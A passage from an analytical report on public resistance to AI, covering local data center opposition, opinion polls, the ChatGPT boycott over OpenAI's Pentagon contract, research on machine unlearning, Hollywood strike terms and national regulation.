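Water came up in more than 40 percent of the disputes that Heatmap studied in 2025, ahead of energy use and electricity prices, according to Gizmodo. In seven case studies, however, Gutierrez and his colleagues found that secrecy recurred more consistently than any other complaint. They sorted passages from nearly 500 documents by theme, with help from a language model. In Indianapolis, Google used a shell company to conceal its involvement for almost six months, until a resident's records request helped a reporter expose it. Google withdrew minutes before the council's vote.

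The other objections vary by site. Residents of Monroe County, Georgia, wanted to keep the area rural, and residents of Peculiar complained about noise. In Pittsylvania County, Virginia, the developer wanted to build a 3,500-megawatt gas plant beside the data center. Opponents cited a Harvard study that estimated the plant's health costs at $625 million, and the county refused the project.

Polling gives the clearest evidence on how energy bills affect support for data centers. In a Politico poll of American voters, the prospect of paying $10 more a month for energy halved support for a nearby data center, according to the Uptime Institute (2026), a data center research body. The poll measured reactions to a hypothetical increase. Whether a given project would raise bills depends on how regulators divide the cost of new power lines.

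There is much less evidence that people refuse data centers because they oppose AI itself. Opposition to AI is not among the five groups of concerns in Gutierrez's study, although he mentions wider questions about the role of AI. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, local control and the speed of AI building. Public records probably understate opposition to AI, because a resident who dislikes it has good reason to talk about water at a zoning hearing, where officials can act on water concerns.

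### What companies have offered

In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay enough for electricity that its data centers would not raise other customers' bills, to replenish more water than it uses, and not to seek local property tax cuts. In March, Microsoft and other large AI companies signed a voluntary pledge at the White House to cover the cost of the power their data centers need. OpenAI announced "community plans" for its Stargate campuses. Some executives now worry more about local resistance than about finding power, according to The Information.

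There is little sign that these promises changed outcomes. Data Center Watch's count fell from 75 projects to 45 after the March pledge, but Relae's third-quarter count was more than double the year before. The published totals don't separate companies that signed from those that didn't, and many developers are small firms that no pledge covers.

Individual projects offer slightly better evidence. Three developers made concessions on water. Beale's plan went ahead, but the Florida developers withdrew after promising their own water system. In San Marcos, Texas, a developer returned with stricter limits on water after an earlier refusal, but the council still voted 5–2 against the project. In Beale's case, the county supervisors had already rezoned the land, so the concessions gave willing officials something to show residents. Gutierrez argues that benefit packages negotiated late are failing,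 but he studied only stopped or stalled projects, so he could not count the packages that worked.

### Less AI, or AI somewhere else?

Most refusals seem to move or reshape a project. Developers told the American Planning Association that they often rework rejected plans to suit residents better. In southern Arizona, proposals multiplied in the year after Tucson's vote. In November SpaceX proposed a data center in neighboring Cochise County that would be the largest in the state (Migoya, 2026, *SpaceX proposes massive data center in Southern Arizona*). The Uptime Institute found that cancellations also tend to come before construction, so developers lose time and planning costs.

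As refusals become more common, developers have more trouble getting enough sites approved. Suppose a developer needs two sites and applies for five. If each has a 50 percent chance of refusal, independently of the others, the developer has an 81 percent chance of getting at least two approvals. If the chance of refusal rises to 80 percent, the chance of getting two approvals falls to 26 percent. Delays matter too, because with 1.4 percent of capacity vacant, a company whose site opens a year late can't easily rent the same computing power elsewhere. Local refusal has therefore probably slowed the growth of computing for AI somewhat, though nobody has measured by how much.

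Projects that move may end up where people are less able to refuse them. Only two of the 46 communities in Gutierrez's study were in the top fifth of the country for low-income residents, and four were in the top fifth for people of color. An even spread would put about nine in each group. Gutierrez treats this as evidence that poorer and more diverse places rarely win. He did not compare the 46 with all proposed sites, so the low counts could also mean that developers propose fewer data centers there.

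The research on mining fits data centers better than it fits health records. A data center, like a mine, has neighbors who live with its noise and demand for water while most of the benefits go elsewhere, and those neighbors can vote out the officials who grant its permits. Patients had no such power over care.data and depended on their GPs to resist for them. But a mine usually brings many local jobs, and Dumbrell and colleagues found that economic benefits for people outside the firm were part of a combination of conditions associated with keeping a social license. Project Blue would create 180 permanent jobs, one for every $20 million of investment, so few households would depend on it.

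A town that refuses a data center usually stops only that site, whereas a town that refuses a mine may stop the ore there from ever being dug, because it can't be mined from anywhere else. English GPs could halt care.data because the program needed all of them to take part, but an AI company needs only enough towns to accept its data centers.

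## What the public thinks of AI and what it can do about it

Most people will never vote on a police camera contract or speak at a hearing about a data center, but they can still stop using an AI product, withhold their data, strike, or vote for politicians who promise to act. Polls show widespread doubts about AI, but more people use it every year. Public refusal has changed how some companies behave but has not yet stopped any company from building a frontier model.

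### What pollsters ask and what people answer

In a late September 2026 survey of 2,140 American adults by the AP-NORC Center, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found almost the same share, 63 percent, in a February survey of 5,119 adults. Pew also offered "not sure" as an answer, and 16 percent chose it, while AP-NORC's results leave almost nobody undecided. The majority therefore doesn't seem to depend on how pollsters treat people without an opinion.

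Three other surveys repeat questions from earlier years: Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) and, for Britain, King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026).

| Survey | Question | Latest answer | Earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 3,488 US adults, June 2026 | Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both? | 52% more concerned, 9% more excited | More concerned: 38% in December 2022, 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 |
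| Gallup, US adults, 2026 | Does AI do more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts? | 39% more harm, 9% more good | More harm: 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 |
| King's College London, 2,055 UK adults, June 2026 | Does AI have more risks than benefits, or more benefits than risks? | 52% more risks, 34% more benefits | 48% more risks, 38% more benefits in October 2023 |

American adults as a whole are about as wary of AI as they were in 2023. In Pew's surveys, concern jumped in the months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and has stayed within two points of its new level since. In Gallup's, the share who see more harm than good fell and then returned to about its 2023 level. Opinion has changed much more among people under 30. From 2024 to 2026, the share of this group who were more concerned than excited rose from 39 to 55 percent in Pew's surveys, and the share who saw more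 harm than good rose from 27 to 47 percent in Gallup's.

The wording of a poll can change its results a good deal. In November 2025 the research foundation Nesta had pollsters ask 2,050 UK adults to choose between two statements. Nesta's *Five essential insights for public sector managers on AI and public trust* reports that 41 percent leaned toward calling AI "dangerous and/or unproven" and unfit for use in the public sector, and 29 percent toward adopting it widely. Someone who thought AI was unproven but worth testing had no good option. When the pollsters asked about one service at a time, more people supported AI than opposed it in health care (38 to 31 percent), but more opposed it in policing (38 to 28 percent). In workshops on a single tool that takes notes for social workers, 83 percent of participants felt positive about its use. Nesta offers such workshops as a way of assessing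 AI tools, so it has an interest in that result, but the Ipsos MORI study of health data also found that people judge the purpose first.

The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) covers many more countries but only AI in government. People rated their confidence, from 0 to 10, that government agencies using AI would achieve each of six outcomes. On average across the OECD's mostly wealthy member countries, 35 percent were confident of none of them. More people expected better-tailored services (43 percent) than expected agencies to protect personal information (32 percent). Many of the doubts are therefore about how governments will behave rather than whether the software will work.

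### Why people use what they distrust

In Pew's February survey, 49 percent of American adults said they used chatbots, up from 33 percent in 2024, and 24 percent used one every day. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users worldwide. Of Pew's respondents, 63 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly, so at least 12 percent, or about a quarter of chatbot users, must have both used chatbots and held that view. The true overlap is probably much larger.

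Some of this use reflects consent, but only to a particular product. Thirty percent of American adults told Pew that using chatbots helps their productivity, and 5 percent said it hurts. Someone who asks a chatbot to rewrite an email has not agreed to how the company gathered its training data or to the next model it builds.

Habit may explain some of the rest. OpenAI reports that people send 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start, though this could also be because they found more tasks the product does well.

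Some people have little choice about encountering AI. *What the UK Thinks About AI* (Gilbert and Zandermann, 2025) distinguishes AI that people choose as a tool from AI that others use around them, such as hiring software. Search engines are somewhere in between. Sixty percent of Americans read the AI summaries at the top of search results, more than use chatbots at all. In the King's survey, 42 percent of British adults said they deliberately limited their use of AI, most often because of concerns about data privacy and security, but 70 percent thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI.

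Gilbert and Zandermann also found that 26 percent of weekly AI users in Britain saw it as a risk to society, compared with 56 percent of people who didn't use it. They think trust and use reinforce each other. That can't be the whole explanation, because young Americans, who use chatbots the most, are growing less comfortable with AI.

People's use of AI is therefore weak evidence that they accept what AI companies are doing. It is better evidence of dependence, which protected My Health Record and the Federated Data Platform once hospitals and clinics relied on them, regardless of public opinion.

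### A boycott with numbers

On February 27, 2026, news broke that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, would not partner with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department the next day. Users organized a boycott, and the analytics company Sensor Tower tracked its effects. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that Americans deleted the ChatGPT app nearly four times as often on February 28 as on the day before. Claude topped Apple's US app rankings, and on March 2 it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

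The number of people using ChatGPT hardly changed. Its daily users in the United States fell by 13 percent that Saturday, but some of that was probably the usual weekend dip, and the number was only 2 percent lower than a week earlier. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times the size of Claude's. QuitGPT, the campaign behind the boycott, claimed 2.5 million participants, but according to Fox 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*, that included people who had only pledged to leave or shared news of the boycott. Even if all of them had left, ChatGPT would have lost about 0.3 percent of its 900 million weekly users, which is about an eighth of the opt-out rate for care.data.

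OpenAI still changed the contract within three days. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) describes new terms that forbid using the company's tools for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from brokers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the original deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Fortune (2026). The ban covers only *intentional* surveillance, and The Intercept (2026) argued that the company's explanations raised more questions than they answered. OpenAI kept the contract and continued to gain users, so it counts as having changed and continued under the definitions used for the data projects.

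The boycott was probably only part of the reason for the new terms, since OpenAI's own employees had also publicly questioned the deal, according to The Decoder. The boycott also can't explain all of ChatGPT's later losses to competitors, because *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026) had reported the trend three weeks before the Pentagon announcement.

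### Taking data back

ChatGPT users can opt out of having OpenAI train its models on their conversations, but only for new conversations. Similarly, late objections from European Facebook users did not affect models Meta had already trained. OpenAI excludes business customers' data by default, while individual users have to change a setting.

Removing data from a finished model is much harder because the model doesn't store each person's data separately. Training adjusts the model's parameters slightly for every passage, so one parameter reflects millions of documents, and nobody can pick out the changes that came from a single post.

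A developer can be sure of removing the data by retraining the model without it. That would be cheap for Foresight, whose training took 768 chip-hours. Meta's model card for Llama 3.1, an open model released in 2024, gives 30.84 million chip-hours for the largest version, about 40,000 times as many. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, one training run would cost $62 million, and the largest runs have grown since. No company will spend that for each person who objects, but it can collect the objections and leave all of that data out of its next model.

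*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposes a way to remove a record with less computation than full retraining. The developer divides the data into separate parts, trains a small model on each and combines their answers. Removing one record then requires retraining only one small model, which with 20 parts takes a twentieth of the computation of a full run. But if 100 people whose records are scattered at random through the data ask for removal, there is a nearly 90 percent chance that all 20 models need retraining. Language models also improve with more data, so 20 models each trained on a twentieth of it would be much weaker than one trained on all of it.

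Most research on unlearning therefore tries to edit the finished model. The simplest method reverses training on the unwanted text, adjusting the parameters to make that text less probable, while ordinary training on other text limits the damage. In *TOFU* (2024), Maini and colleagues tested several such methods. They taught a model about 200 invented authors, tried to make it forget some of them, and compared the result with a model that had never been trained on those authors. None of the methods worked well.

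*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), by Zhang and colleagues, found that models edited to forget information often still contained it in hidden form. The edited models retained an average of 21 percent of the targeted knowledge, but that figure rose to 83 percent when the researchers rounded the models' parameters, a routine way to make models cheaper to run. The study used models far smaller than today's frontier models, and newer methods may do better. Even so, a regulator could use the same test to check a developer's claim that it had removed someone's data.

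Regulators can also order a company to delete a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a small photo storage company that had misled its users, delete the facial recognition models it had built from their pictures. A frontier developer and its users would lose far more from such an order.

### What strikers won in 2023

American screenwriters and actors have won some of the clearest limits on AI so far. The writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and the actors for 118, partly over AI. Under the writers' contract, AI cannot count as a writer, studios can't require writers to use it, and studios must tell writers when material they are given came from AI. The actors won rules on consent and pay for digital copies of performers.

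The studios agreed because they needed the strikers to make films and television, which made the unions gatekeepers. But the contracts bind studios, not the companies that build AI models. The contracts also left open whether studios could train AI on existing scripts, and the writers' union only reserved its right to object. A novelist or illustrator whose work is already in a training collection can't pressure an AI developer by refusing to work, because the developer doesn't need their labor.

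### Elections and national law

Many people want governments to do more about AI. In a survey of 3,513 UK residents, 72 percent said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 percent in 2023 (Ada Lovelace Institute, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort*, 2025). In a later poll by the same institute, 89 percent supported an independent AI regulator (CIR Magazine, *Public support independent AI regulation*). Many Americans have little faith in the government and parties that would have to write such laws. In Pew's February survey, 67 percent had little or no confidence that the US government would regulate AI effectively. In an AP-NORC survey, 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, a larger share than trusted either one.

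In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and they will control them from January 2027. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that campaign groups favoring AI safety had done well and the industry's groups badly, and judged strong AI legislation much more likely than before. The law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). A federal law would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses, and Trump has resisted slowing AI development for fear of helping China (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

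The election has so far changed who sets the agenda in Congress but has not changed the law. Voters had a more immediate effect through local measures on data centers. California and New York have passed laws that require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but neither law gives residents a way to refuse a model.

Italy has taken the strongest action against a leading chatbot. In March 2023 its data protection regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in the country. Four weeks later the service returned with clearer notices, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. A national authority can therefore force a company to withdraw a product quickly, at least while few people depend on it.

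### Does refusal matter if someone else will do the work?

Competition can make refusal pointless. A customer who leaves ChatGPT for Claude is still paying a frontier developer. In 2018, after thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon, Google let the contract lapse, and Palantir took over much of the work. In 2026, OpenAI announced its deal with the Pentagon one day after the news about Anthropic. The argument about countries is that if one stops developing AI, its rivals will gain the technology anyway and it will lose any say in how AI develops. This argument applies especially to models that anyone can download, because no government can recall them.

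The argument is strongest against refusals that target one company. A law binds every company that wants to sell in a country, and the Italian order would have done the same if the regulator had applied it to all chatbots. Competition with China is still a reason for caution, but most Americans don't see it as an overriding one. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

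Developers also depend on people who can hurt them without stopping AI as a whole. They need regulators' permission to use personal data in Europe, business customers who pay for large contracts, engineers whom a competitor would gladly hire, and investors who watch for slowing growth. Nolan reported that ChatGPT's shrinking market share could complicate OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public. Gunningham and colleagues likewise found that neighbors of pulp mills had influence mainly through regulators and customers. There is less evidence for AI, but OpenAI quickly changed its Pentagon contract after daily users fell only 2 percent, which suggests that the company was worried about more than lost subscriptions.
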